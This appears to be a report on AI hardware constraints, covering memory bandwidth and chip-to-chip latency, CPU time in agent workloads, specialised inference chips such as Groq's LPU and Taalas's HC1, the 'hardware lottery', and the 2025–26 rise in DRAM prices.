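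HBM has also become more expensive. Ma and Patterson report that its price per unit of bandwidth rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, before the general surge in memory prices in 2026. A dollar therefore bought about a quarter less HBM bandwidth in 2025 than in 2023, while over roughly the same period the average dollar spent on AI chips came to buy 2.5 times as much peak arithmetic. The price of bandwidth from ordinary memory fell to 45% of its 2022 level by 2025, but ordinary memory is far too slow to supply an AI chip with data.

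### Spreading a model over many chips

Two chips have twice the memory bandwidth of one, so a company can partly make up for slow improvement in each chip by buying more of them. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped has grown about fourfold a year. Bandwidth per chip grows by perhaps 30% to 40% a year, so most of the total increase comes from growth in the number of chips.

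Using more chips works well for serving more users, but less well for giving one user a faster answer. If eight chips each hold an eighth of the model's parameters, together they can read all the parameters in an eighth of the time one chip would take. But they then have to combine their partial results, usually several times every few layers, and each exchange takes a minimum amount of time however little data it carries.

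Suppose the 70-gigabyte model needs 160 exchanges per token and each takes 5 microseconds. The exchanges then add 0.8 milliseconds to each token. With eight chips, reading the model takes 1.1 milliseconds, so the user gets about 530 tokens per second instead of the 910 that the bandwidth would allow. With 64 chips, the user gets about 1,070 instead of 7,300. Adding more chips can't push the speed past 1,250 tokens per second, because the exchanges would still take 0.8 milliseconds.

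Messages between chips are small in decode, so reducing delay helps more than increasing bandwidth. Ma and Patterson point out that designers of AI networks had focused on bandwidth, because training needed many chips while earlier inference programs usually ran on one. Google's TPU 8i has shorter routes between chips, which reflects the change in priorities. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a paper on the next decade of AI hardware, predicts that delay, link bandwidth and coordination will become the main constraints as models spread over more chips.

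### What training runs lose

Training mostly resembles prefill because the chips process many tokens together, but its utilisation (the share of peak speed it achieves) is still well below 100%. Meta reported 38% to 43% for training its language model Llama 3.1 405B. The H100 chips it used therefore averaged about 380 to 430 trillion useful 16-bit operations per second, out of a peak of 990 trillion. CoreWeave, a cloud company, has reported more than 50% on chips of the H100's generation and puts typical public results at 35% to 45%.

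The chips often spend some of the lost time on extra arithmetic. These figures count only the operations that the model strictly needs, but programmers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. According to Gholami and colleagues, this can reduce the memory needed by up to a factor of five in exchange for 20% more arithmetic. A chip that uses this method at 40% utilisation is therefore performing arithmetic at 48% of its peak speed.

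Larger training runs make communication between chips harder. The chips calculate corrections for one batch of training data and update the parameters before they start on the next batch. Within a batch, each layer needs the output of the layer before it. Because these steps must happen in order, a company that wants to finish a larger run in the same time has to divide each step among more chips.

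Dividing the work among more chips increases the amount of data moved per operation. In a matrix multiplication, a chip's share of the work can be thought of as a solid block. The number of operations is proportional to the block's volume, and the amount of data to its surface area. If eight times as many chips share the work, each block is half as long in every direction. Its volume falls to an eighth but its surface area only to a quarter, so the chips move twice as much data per operation.

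Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a three-month training run could get before data movement became a serious problem, assuming H100s and the training methods of the time. Utilisation starts to fall noticeably above about 10^28 operations, roughly a hundred times the largest run of 2024. Specialised high-speed links between servers could raise that threshold to about 10^30. At about 10^31, the delays between successive steps make a three-month run impossible at any utilisation.

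These limits come from a simplified model rather than an experiment, which would have needed millions of GPUs. The model leaves out some communication and assumes that the work divides evenly, so real training runs could reach their limits at smaller sizes. Better training methods could raise the limits. Larger batches would reduce the number of sequential steps, but beyond a certain size a larger batch adds little to what the network learns. Networks with fewer, wider layers would also help if they learned as well as deep ones. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that better links alone would allow runs at most a hundred times as large.

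### The work that agents leave to CPUs

AI agents use other software as they work through a task. When a coding agent changes a program, its language model writes the change on a GPU, but a CPU compiles the program and runs the tests. Until the results come back, the GPU is idle or handles another user's request.

*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) timed five kinds of agent on two computers, one with a faster GPU. The table shows the share of total time that four of these kinds of agent spent on tools rather than on the language model.

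| Task | Tools' share, slower GPU | Tools' share, faster GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a document collection | 81–83% | up to 89% |
| Chemistry with large molecules | 85% | 88% |
| Writing and running code | 25–38% | up to 65% |
| Mathematics with an online calculator | about 12% | about 23% |

The faster GPU shortened inference but not the tool calls, so the tools' share of the total time rose. The highest figures depend on the choice of tasks and models. The document search compared each question with an entire 115-gigabyte collection on the CPU, and none of the language models had more than 32 billion parameters. Larger models would have spent longer on inference. Two of the five researchers work at Intel, which sells CPUs.

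In other measurements, the language model takes a much larger share of the running time. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* found that inference took 71% to 98% of the total, depending on the benchmark and the model. No single figure is typical of all agents, but for many of them CPU work still takes less time than inference.

In real use, a few long tool calls account for most of the tool time. *TraceLab* (2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Only 4% of the tool calls took longer than a minute, but they made up 85% of the time spent on tools. Even if all the shorter calls took no time, tool time would fall by only 15%.

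### Amdahl's law for a whole task

Amdahl's law also applies when one part of a task moves to faster hardware. The whole task speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n), where p is that part's share of the original running time and n is the factor by which that part speeds up.

Suppose an agent takes 100 minutes to finish a task, 80 of them for inference and 20 for tools. If inference becomes ten times as fast, inference takes 8 minutes and the task takes 28, so the task is 3.6 times as fast. Another tenfold improvement in inference saves only about 7 more minutes. Faster inference alone can never make the task more than five times as fast, because the tools still take 20 minutes.

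Using the time shares in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics*, the most that faster inference could speed up a whole task ranges from about 3.4-fold, where inference takes 71% of the time, to 50-fold, where it takes 98%. The coding results of Raj and colleagues show the effect at a smaller scale. The tools' share of the time rose from 38% on one computer to 65% on the other. If the tools took equally long on both, inference was three times as fast on the second computer, but the whole task was only 1.7 times as fast.

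In practice, CPUs also improve, and decode improves more slowly than arithmetic. As a rough illustration, suppose inference speeds up by 30% a year, in line with memory bandwidth, and the tools speed up by 17% a year, the lowest of the CPU growth rates for 2005–2016. After ten years, the 80 minutes of inference would fall to 5.8 minutes, and the 20 minutes of tool use would fall to 4.2 minutes. The task would be ten times as fast, but tools would take up 42% of its running time, up from 20%. Better software could change either rate.

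### Buying more CPUs

The usual reply is that a company can run the slow parts in parallel or buy more hardware for them. A company with thousands of agents can use a GPU for one agent while a CPU runs another's tests. If the CPUs can't keep up, the company can buy more of them. No single task finishes earlier, but the company completes more tasks per hour.

Gustafson's law expresses a related idea, that people often use faster machines to do more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (Lu, 2026) gives the formula as (1 − p) + p × n, where n is the number of processors. With p = 0.8 and n = 10, this equals 8.2. In the 100-minute task, an agent with tenfold faster inference could spend the same 80 minutes on ten times as much reasoning, and so do 8.2 times as much work overall. This is only worth doing if the extra reasoning improves the result.

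Data centres are already adding CPUs. Tech Times' *CPU Walkout Confirmed* (2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told investors in April 2026 that data centres had gone from one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for every four, and were heading towards equal numbers. Tan has an obvious interest in that forecast, but Intel's sales support it. Its revenue from data centres and AI rose 78% in a year to $7.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). Higher prices account for some of the increase.

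CPUs would remain a small part of spending even if demand kept growing quickly. Millward (2026) reports in *AMD Q2 Earnings* that AMD expects the market for server CPUs to reach about $220 billion a year by 2030 and the market for AI chips in data centres about $1.4 trillion. CPUs would then make up about 14% of the combined spending, even counting CPUs not used for AI.

Factories can't currently make enough server CPUs. By May 2026, Tech Times reports, buyers waited 8 to 12 weeks for AMD's and up to six months for some of Intel's, compared with one or two weeks in normal times. Intel still couldn't meet demand in the third quarter, according to *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026). The company is converting production lines in Oregon from PC chips to server chips, but Tom's Hardware's *Intel shifts production capacity from consumer to server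 CPUs* reports that the converted lines won't start production until the second half of 2027.

A shortage ends when new factories open, but extra CPUs may still do little to speed up a single task. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent's work on 39 programming and system tasks, then replayed the same steps on an Intel desktop CPU with different settings. Excluding the language model's time, going from one core to four made the median task only 3% to 5% faster, and going from four to eight made almost no difference.

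Raising the clock rate helped more, but going from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz made the median task only 15% to 17% faster. Faster cache and on-chip connections added little, so the agent probably spent much of the remaining time waiting for something other than the processor, such as a disk or a download. These results come from one desktop chip and one set of tasks. Adiletta and colleagues also describe a server experiment in which going from two cores to eight cut a question-answering agent's delay 13-fold. Four times as many cores can't normally do that, so the two-core setup was probably overloaded.

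Agents that run side by side also compete for the parts of a CPU that its cores share. In another server experiment in the study, eight agents ran 1.22 times slower when they shared 128 cores than when each had 16 to itself. Raj and colleagues found that document search stopped gaining from larger batches at 16 to 32 simultaneous requests, as the processor's shared cache and the disk became overloaded. Better scheduling recovered some of the loss by splitting the requests into smaller groups, so that the CPU could work on one while the GPU worked on another. The median request then finished up to 1.7 times as fast.

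## How closely can chips be fitted to today's AI methods?

Designers can make an AI chip faster by limiting what it can do. In an extreme case, a chip from the start-up Taalas has a single language model fixed in its circuits and generates text for one user about 70 times as fast as a GPU. The chip can never run another model, and its model was already 19 months old when the chip came out. Almost all spending still goes to GPUs and similar chips, which can run nearly any neural network but work best on matrix multiplication. Researchers whose methods rely on other operations are therefore at a disadvantage.

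### GPUs and TPUs

GPUs are the most flexible AI chips. A method that doesn't suit a GPU's matrix circuits can still run on its ordinary ones, though much more slowly. A GPU's main weakness for language models is that it has to fetch the parameters from separate memory for every token. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Nvidia's H200 reads about 4.8 terabytes per second from memory, so it can generate at most about 300 tokens per second for one user.

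The H200's actual speed is probably about 230 tokens per second. Taalas claims that its own chip produces 17,000 tokens per second, 74 times the H200's speed, according to *Hardwired*, a newsletter article. The H200 figure comes from a competitor, but it is close enough to the theoretical limit to be plausible.

Google's TPUs are narrower. Their grids of multipliers speed up matrix multiplication, but do little for a program that mostly sorts, searches or makes decisions. In April 2026, Google announced separate TPUs for training and inference, the first time it has split them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. Converge Digest reports Google's claim that the training chip, the TPU 8t, does up to 2.7 times as much training per dollar as the previous generation. No independent test supports that figure yet, and part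 of the gain may come from 4-bit arithmetic.

The split is a mild form of specialisation, because both chips can still run many different networks. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* also recommends the inference chip for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Google has also widened the use of its TPUs by expanding SparseCore, a unit that looks up entries in very large tables. According to Google's *Ironwood*, the expanded version can also speed up financial and scientific programs.

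### Separate chips for prefill and decode

Prefill needs fast arithmetic and decode needs fast memory. A GPU has both, so part of it is idle in each phase. Some companies already assign one group of GPUs to prefill and another to decode. Nvidia planned to go further with Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill that it announced in September 2025.

Lockwood's *Rubin CPX* describes the design, which had 128 gigabytes of graphics memory, a slower type than HBM, and 20% more 4-bit arithmetic speed than Nvidia's standard Rubin GPU. The slower memory would have done little harm. On the B200's figures, a B200 with only a sixth of its memory bandwidth would still run prefill on a 2,000-token input at full arithmetic speed.

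Nvidia withdrew the chip about six months later, before it had shipped any, so there are no measured speeds. In a press session published in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026), Nvidia vice-president Ian Buck called it "still a good idea" but said the company wanted to focus on decode. He argued that prefill only determines how long a user waits for the first token, and that a company can shorten that wait by adding ordinary GPUs. ServeTheHome notes that Nvidia never officially cancelled the chip. Zuhair writes in *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs* that it may return in 2028 with Feynman, a later generation of GPUs.

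A company that buys separate chips for prefill and decode also has to guess its mix of work in advance. If it buys 40 prefill chips and 60 decode chips, and its users then start sending shorter questions and asking for longer answers, it might need only 20 of the prefill chips. The other 20 would be too slow at reading memory to help much with decode. With 100 identical GPUs, the company could reassign 20 of them from prefill to decode.

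### Keeping the model on the chip

Another way to speed up decode is to keep the parameters in static random-access memory (SRAM) on the processor itself. SRAM is much faster than HBM, but each bit normally takes six transistors, so a chip can hold little of it.

Groq, a start-up, builds its language processing unit (LPU) around such memory. Nvidia licensed the design non-exclusively in December 2025, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026). It now sells the design as the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 LPUs. Buck said that an LPU reads its memory about seven times as fast as a GPU reads HBM. But each LPU holds only 500 megabytes, compared with 280 gigabytes for a Rubin GPU. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so the parameters alone would fill 2,000 LPUs, or nearly eight racks. The key-value caches would need many more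 LPUs. Buck said that running such models on LPUs alone was too expensive.

Nvidia therefore divides each layer of the model between the two kinds of chip. In a mixture-of-experts model, the LPUs hold the experts, while the GPUs hold the caches and handle attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones. The chips pass intermediate results back and forth as they work through the layers.

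Buck said that two LPX racks and one rack of GPUs could do work that would otherwise take dozens of LPX racks. This is hard to reconcile with the size of the largest models, because two LPX racks have 256 gigabytes of on-chip memory, about a quarter of what a trillion parameters need at 8 bits, and the current LPU doesn't support 4-bit numbers. Either the claim applies to smaller models or some of a model's experts have to stay outside the LPUs.

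The best speed measurement so far is for a much smaller model, Gemma 4 31B. In August 2026, Nvidia reported that the LPX had produced 3,400 tokens per second with a 100,000-token input in a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems. Nvidia says this is four times the speed of the nearest competitor. At 8 bits each, the model's 31 billion parameters would fit in 62 LPUs. For trillion-parameter models, Nvidia's product page gives only a projection, of up to 35 times as much output per megawatt.

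Even Nvidia expects a limited market for the LPX. Buck said it would add nothing for many common uses, including ordinary chatbots, recommendation systems and work that isn't urgent, because GPU racks already serve them well. He sees its main use in AI agents that exchange messages with one another, since human reading speed doesn't limit how fast they can work.

Cerebras, another chip company, gets more SRAM by making a chip 57 times the size of an H100. This chip, the WSE-3, takes up most of a silicon wafer and has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. Willison (2024), in *Cerebras Inference*, got 1,833 tokens per second from Llama 3.1 8B on the company's public demonstration. Unlike an LPU, the WSE-3 can also train models. But Llama's 70-billion-parameter version takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, more than three of these chips can hold. A trillion-parameter model would need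 23 of them even at 8 bits. AMD and Cerebras have announced a joint inference system.

### One model in the circuits

Taalas builds a model's parameters into the chip, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them. Its HC1 stores Llama 3.1 8B in read-only memory, which is fixed when the chip is made. *Hardwired* reports a claim by the company's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, that a single transistor can store four bits and do the associated multiplication. A small amount of SRAM holds the key-value cache and extra parameters for customers to adjust the model. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic names delay and cost as the two main barriers to wider use of AI.

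The speed claim has some independent support. In *AI inference cast in silicon*, heise online reports reaching almost 16,000 tokens per second on the company's public chatbot, and gives a figure of 609 for Groq's own service, which predates Nvidia's version of the LPU.

| Chip | Where the parameters are | Llama 3.1 8B, tokens per second for one user | What it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Separate memory | about 230 | Nearly any network, including training |
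| Groq LPU | SRAM on many chips | 609 | Inference for models that fit |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | SRAM on one huge chip | 1,833 | Models that fit, including training |
| Taalas HC1 | Fixed in the circuits | almost 16,000 | This model only |

The table overstates the HC1's advantage in two ways. First, Taalas stores each parameter in only 3 or 6 bits (Willison 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*). This clearly lowers the quality of the answers, according to *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter article by a Taalas contractor. Second, the table compares the chips serving only one user at a time. A GPU can serve many users in the same step, and an H200 that kept about 70 users at nearly full speed would produce as many tokens in total as the HC1 does for one. The cost per token therefore depends on how many users each chip can serve at once and on the chip's price, which Taalas had not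 announced for the HC1 at launch.

Model size is a more serious limit. The HC1 measures 815 square millimetres, about as large as a single die can be, and holds 8 billion parameters. At that density, a trillion-parameter model would need 125 chips. Taalas planned to fit 20 billion parameters on its next chip, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Hårdkodad AI med galen prestanda*, but a trillion-parameter model would still need 50 of them.

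The chip also becomes outdated when its model does. Hardwareluxx's *Taalas HC1* reports a development cost of $30 million. Adapting the chip to a new model requires changing only its metal layers, which Taalas says takes about two months, but users of the new model must still buy new chips. Nvidia's AI chips typically last three to six years. To match a GPU's lifetime work per dollar, a company that changes its model every year would therefore need a Taalas chip to do three to six times as much work per dollar in its one year of use as the GPU does in a year.

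This could still be worthwhile for simple jobs that don't need the newest model, such as sorting emails or transcribing speech. AMD apparently sees a market, since it agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas for an undisclosed sum, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). The deal still needed regulatory approval when it was announced, according to AMD.

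### The hardware lottery

Specialised chips are fitted to AI methods, but they also influence which methods succeed. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

For decades, the available hardware suited neural networks poorly. By 1989, researchers had most of the necessary parts, including backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust each parameter during training. But CPUs handled large matrix multiplications badly, so training networks with many layers was impractical. Much of the specialised AI hardware of the 1980s was built for programs that reasoned with logical rules, then the main approach to AI. A few companies and laboratories did build chips for neural networks, but each new version cost too much, and there was no consumer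 market to pay for it.

GPUs already had a market because people bought them for video games. In the 2000s, researchers found that the same chips suited neural networks. Hooker compares two projects to show how much this mattered. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with a small number of GPUs (Hooker gives four, plus two CPU cores).

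Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that no entry in an annual competition to recognise the contents of photographs had an error rate below 25% in 2010 or 2011. In 2012, AlexNet became the first entry to get below 25%. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had trained this neural network on two GPUs made for games. The result was a turning point for computer vision, and research in the field soon moved to neural networks.

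The available data had changed along with the hardware. The competition used ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images that did not exist in the 1990s, and Hwang treats both data and computing power as essential. Nobody can know how much earlier neural networks would have succeeded with better chips, and Hooker acknowledges that this kind of claim is hard to test. The case also shows that a good idea can survive a long period of unsuitable hardware, so it is better evidence that such hardware delays ideas than that it eliminates them.

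### What happens when software moves to another chip

In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured how well AI software moves between GPUs and TPUs. They tested three widely used libraries of ready-made functions: TensorFlow and JAX, both from Google, and PyTorch, which began at Meta. From each library they took about 65 functions, made up of the 20 most used and a random sample of the rest, and ran each function's own tests on both kinds of chip.

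| Library | Functions that failed at least partly on a GPU | Functions that failed at least partly on a TPU | Working functions that were slower on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

Of the PyTorch functions that worked on both chips, 81% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. The largest slowdown was in a sorting function, which went from 0.16 milliseconds to 948 milliseconds. Popular functions were no more reliable, since 46% of PyTorch's 20 most-used functions failed at least partly on the TPU. JAX did well because Google had designed it with TPUs in mind.

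The study probably exaggerates how much real programs slow down. Each test ran for a very short time, so preparing the code and moving data to the TPU could take longer than the calculation itself. In a training run that lasts weeks, these steps take up a much smaller share of the time. Some failures were minor, such as results that missed a test's precision requirement because of the TPU's 16-bit number format. Many TensorFlow functions had also failed before anyone moved them to a TPU.

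The study used a 2022 version of PyTorch, which needed an add-on to run on TPUs. In 2026 Google began to offer direct support for PyTorch, at first as a preview, so the study's exact percentages are out of date. The difference between JAX and PyTorch still shows that good results on a new chip depend on somebody paying to adapt the software.

### Are new methods harder to find?

An unusual method must run well enough on existing chips to compete with methods that those chips already suit. Hooker's main example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to recognise objects from different angles. Its unusual steps ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. Capsule networks may have been a dead end anyway, but running them so slowly made that harder to find out.

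Suppose a new method can reach the same result as a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a fifth as many operations. If it runs at 2% of a GPU's peak speed and the transformer runs at 40%, the new method takes four times as long. It therefore looks worse to a researcher with a limited budget, even though it would be five times as fast on a chip that suited both methods equally.

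The disadvantage has grown since 2012. AlexNet ran on ordinary 32-bit circuits, which any other method could use just as well. On an H100, a method that can't use the matrix circuits gives up a factor of about 15 in arithmetic speed. Small tests of unusual ideas have still become cheaper. At growth of a third a year, a dollar bought about 13 times as much 32-bit GPU arithmetic in 2021 as in 2012. Showing that such an idea beats a transformer at large scale is harder, because the transformer has gained more from the same hardware.

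Chip makers adapt to new methods, but usually after the methods have proved useful. Hooker predicted in 2020 that chips would soon support numbers with fewer bits and networks with many zeros, because researchers already agreed that both were useful. Nvidia's GPUs now support 4-bit numbers and zeros in a fixed pattern, but not zeros in random places.

Even companies with radically different hardware now adapt to the transformer. Extropic makes a chip whose circuits produce random values, which suits some less common kinds of AI model. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) presents a family of transformer-like models for the chip, because transformers account for so much of the demand. The company claims energy savings of more than 100-fold over GPUs. It still expects its hardware to lead to new kinds of model in the long run.

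### The case for programmable chips

Lu makes the opposite argument, that AI methods change too fast for very narrow chips to take over. His version of Amdahl's law considers a designer who gives a share x of a chip to specialised circuits and leaves the rest programmable. The running time, compared with a fully programmable chip, is

T = (1 − S) / (1 + (R − 1)x) + S / (1 − x)

R is the efficiency of the specialised circuits relative to the programmable ones. S is the share of the work in which more computing keeps improving the result. Lu assumes that researchers keep changing how they do this part of the work, so it has to run on the programmable circuits. Specialised circuits speed up the rest, but they leave less space for the programmable circuits, which slows this part down.

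Circuits specialized for today's AI methods are worth including on a chip only if R, their efficiency relative to general-purpose circuits, is greater than 1 / (1 − S), where S is the share of the work that keeps changing. If they are ten times as efficient and half the work keeps changing, the best design gives them a sixth of the chip and cuts the running time by 20%. If they are ten times as efficient but 90% of the work keeps changing, the best design leaves them out. With 90% of the work still changing, making them 20 times as efficient would justify giving them only about 2% of the chip and would save less than 1% of the time.

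The model contains no measurements, and its result depends on its main assumption, that specialised circuits cannot speed up the changing part. Lu also counts matrix circuits as programmable, because many different networks can use them. The argument therefore favours GPUs and TPUs over chips like the HC1, rather than opposing AI chips in general. It is also consistent with the origins of deep learning. As Lu recounts, early graphics chips had fixed circuits for effects such as lighting, and manufacturers later replaced these with programmable ones. Without that change, researchers could hardly have used GPUs for neural networks.

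Recent experience gives Lu some support. Buck said that in four months Nvidia's engineers made DeepSeek and similar models run four times as fast on GPUs that customers already owned. Nvidia sells these GPUs, so the figure may reflect the best case, but the owner of a chip with fixed circuits could gain much less from new software. The LPX shows the drawback of a less flexible schedule. Nvidia could make few changes to the LPU before production, so it can't add 4-bit arithmetic until the next version.

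But the DeepSeek project also supports Hooker's argument. Nvidia has about 400 engineers on such work and used 1.2 million GPU-hours. A company will commit that much to a model that many customers run, but not to a researcher's untested idea. A reprogrammable chip helps a new method only if somebody writes fast code for that method. Nvidia's engineers now use AI to write some of this code, which could help unpopular methods most if the tools become cheap and reliable.

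### Does each design need its own forecast?

Forecasts of AI computing power usually extend trends in FLOP/s, memory bandwidth or electricity use. This works well while most chips share a basic design, since a chip with better specifications usually does more useful work. It works less well across different designs. Groq's LPU has no HBM, so it would count as zero in a forecast based on HBM bandwidth. The HC1 doesn't fetch its parameters from memory, so neither its bandwidth nor its FLOP/s would predict its speed.

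One alternative is to forecast each class of design separately, based on what holds it back. For GPUs this is mainly utilisation. For LPUs it is the small amount of SRAM on each chip and the number of chips a large model needs. For Cerebras it is partly how many wafer-sized chips TSMC can make with a process developed for them. Solving one of these problems can suddenly improve that class while the others continue as before, which a single trend line for all chips would miss.

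The objection to using bandwidth to compare chips is stronger than the objection to using FLOP/s. FuriosaAI, for example, builds a chip around tensor contraction, a more general form of matrix multiplication, and the chip can do more useful work per FLOP than a GPU. But it performs the same kind of multiplications and additions, and gains by reusing data more often, which raises its utilisation. Its FLOP therefore remain comparable with a GPU's if one counts those a program actually achieves instead of the peak. There is no such simple correction for bandwidth. This also matters for regulation, since American export rules use total processing performance (TPP) and the bandwidth of separate memory chips to decide which AI chips need controls. A chip that keeps all its data in SRAM has no separate memory chips, so its bandwidth under the second measure is zero, however fast the chip is.

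Unusual chip designs still provide too little of the total AI computing to matter much. All the chips in Epoch AI's sales data, on which buyers spent about $196 billion in 2025, are GPUs or matrix-based chips like the TPU. The data leave out Groq and Cerebras, so they don't give an exact share. If buyers had also spent a hypothetical $4 billion on unusual designs that year, those designs would have made up about 2% of total spending. A forecast to 2028 could probably treat all AI chips as one class with little loss of accuracy.

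Separate forecasts would also rest on very little data. Taalas has shown one chip and Nvidia has released one generation of the LPX, which is too little to establish a trend. These designs matter more for how fast a single AI agent can work. A company can buy a few LPX racks to finish its most urgent tasks much sooner, even though the world's total computing power would hardly change.

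## What has happened to computing outside AI?

Thompson and Spanuth expected work left on general-purpose chips to improve slowly, but computing outside AI has got worse in two ways. Ordinary memory became several times as expensive in 2025–26 as manufacturers shifted their focus to AI servers. Nvidia's GB300 also does 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific programs need, at about a quarter of the speed of its leading chip from 2016. Some users have avoided these problems by rewriting a program or replacing it with a neural network. AI spending also helps pay for manufacturing processes used to make CPUs.

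### Why ordinary memory became scarce

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) holds the data a computer is working on. PCs and ordinary servers use plain DRAM, while AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM dies. Makers produce the same circuits for both on the same production lines and only assemble them differently, according to Computer Weekly's *Chip makers warn of a looming shortage in DRAM and SSD*.

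A gigabyte of HBM also takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, according to an executive at Micron, one of the three largest memory makers, cited in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026). If a factory that makes 100 million gigabytes of ordinary DRAM moved a tenth of its wafers to HBM, it would make 90 million gigabytes of ordinary DRAM and only about 3.3 million of HBM.

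Makers accepted this loss of volume because HBM earned them more. In mid-2025, the HBM3e generation sold for more than four times the price of DDR5, the current type of ordinary DRAM, according to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). Since HBM takes three times the wafer capacity for the same amount of memory, each wafer of it brought in at least a third more revenue than a wafer of DDR5, before subtracting the extra cost of stacking. The research firm TrendForce expected rising prices to make DDR5 the more profitable of the two by early 2026, which would give makers a reason to move capacity back.

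PC buyers would have gained little from that, because servers also need ordinary DRAM. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reports that makers were moving their most advanced processes and new capacity to server DRAM as well as HBM. AI agents add to this demand because they run many of their tools on CPUs. As server CPUs became easier to get in late 2026, cloud companies ordered more memory for general-purpose servers, according to UDN's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*.

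### How far prices rose

Large buyers pay contract prices that they negotiate with memory makers. In late 2025, TrendForce raised its estimate of the fourth-quarter increase in ordinary DRAM contract prices from 8–13% to 45–50%. It first forecast an increase of 55–60% for the first quarter of 2026, then raised that to 90–95%. An increase of 45–50% followed by one of 90–95% would nearly triple the price in six months. For the fourth quarter of 2026, the expected increase was down to 10–15%, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

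As a rough check, the DRAM industry's revenue rose 4.7-fold in a year, from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Evertiq, *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25*, 2025) to $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (UDN, *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*). If output grew by the 23% that TrendForce had predicted for 2026, the average price per bit rose almost fourfold. Part of this reflects a larger share of expensive HBM.

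In November 2026, the contract price of a common one-gigabyte PC memory chip reached a record $28. The price had risen for eight months in a row, but the latest increase was only 1.8%, down from 4% to 25% in earlier months, according to HeadTopics' *AI 수요에도 D램 상승세 둔화, 낸드 23개월 만에 하락 전환*. The price is high partly because the chip is an older type, DDR4, that the largest makers are phasing out. Newer memory has become expensive too. Tom's Hardware's *RAM price tracking 2026* found that a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit, which cost $100 to $200 in October 2025, now starts at $430.

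Gartner, another research firm, predicted that DRAM and solid-state drives together would cost 130% more by the end of 2026. The Indian Express reports that Gartner expected this to raise PC prices by 17% and cut PC shipments by 10.4% compared with 2025. The two price forecasts are consistent if memory and storage had made up about 13% of a PC's price and PC makers passed the whole increase on to buyers.

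Gartner also expected consumers to keep their PCs 20% longer and businesses 15% longer. If the number of PCs in use stays the same, keeping them 20% longer cuts yearly replacement sales by about 17%. In Thompson and Spanuth's cycle, slow CPU progress causes this kind of fall in sales. Here the cause is more expensive memory, which would reduce sales even if each new CPU were much better than the last.

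### A shortage or a lasting change?

Memory makers say the shortage will last for years. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, according to TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix*. Samsung's chief financial officer said in mid-2026 that shortages would probably worsen in 2027 and that supply would stay tight through 2028, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch* (2026) reports. Both companies benefit when customers believe these forecasts, because a buyer who fears a long shortage will sign a contract at a high price.

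Their customers have signed such contracts. 권 (2026), in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*, reports that SK Hynix has committed more than half of its 2027–28 capacity to long-term deals. Counting deals still under negotiation, the company considers its DRAM and HBM output effectively sold until 2029.

New factories also take years to build. Maruccia writes in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* that most new capacity will arrive in 2027 or 2028. Makers would need to raise output by about 12% a year to close the gap, but the research firm Counterpoint expects only 7.5%. The slow growth is partly deliberate. Samsung told investors in 2025 that it would limit its expansion to avoid risking a glut, according to PC Gamer's *Sky-high DRAM prices are set to stick around beyond 2028*.

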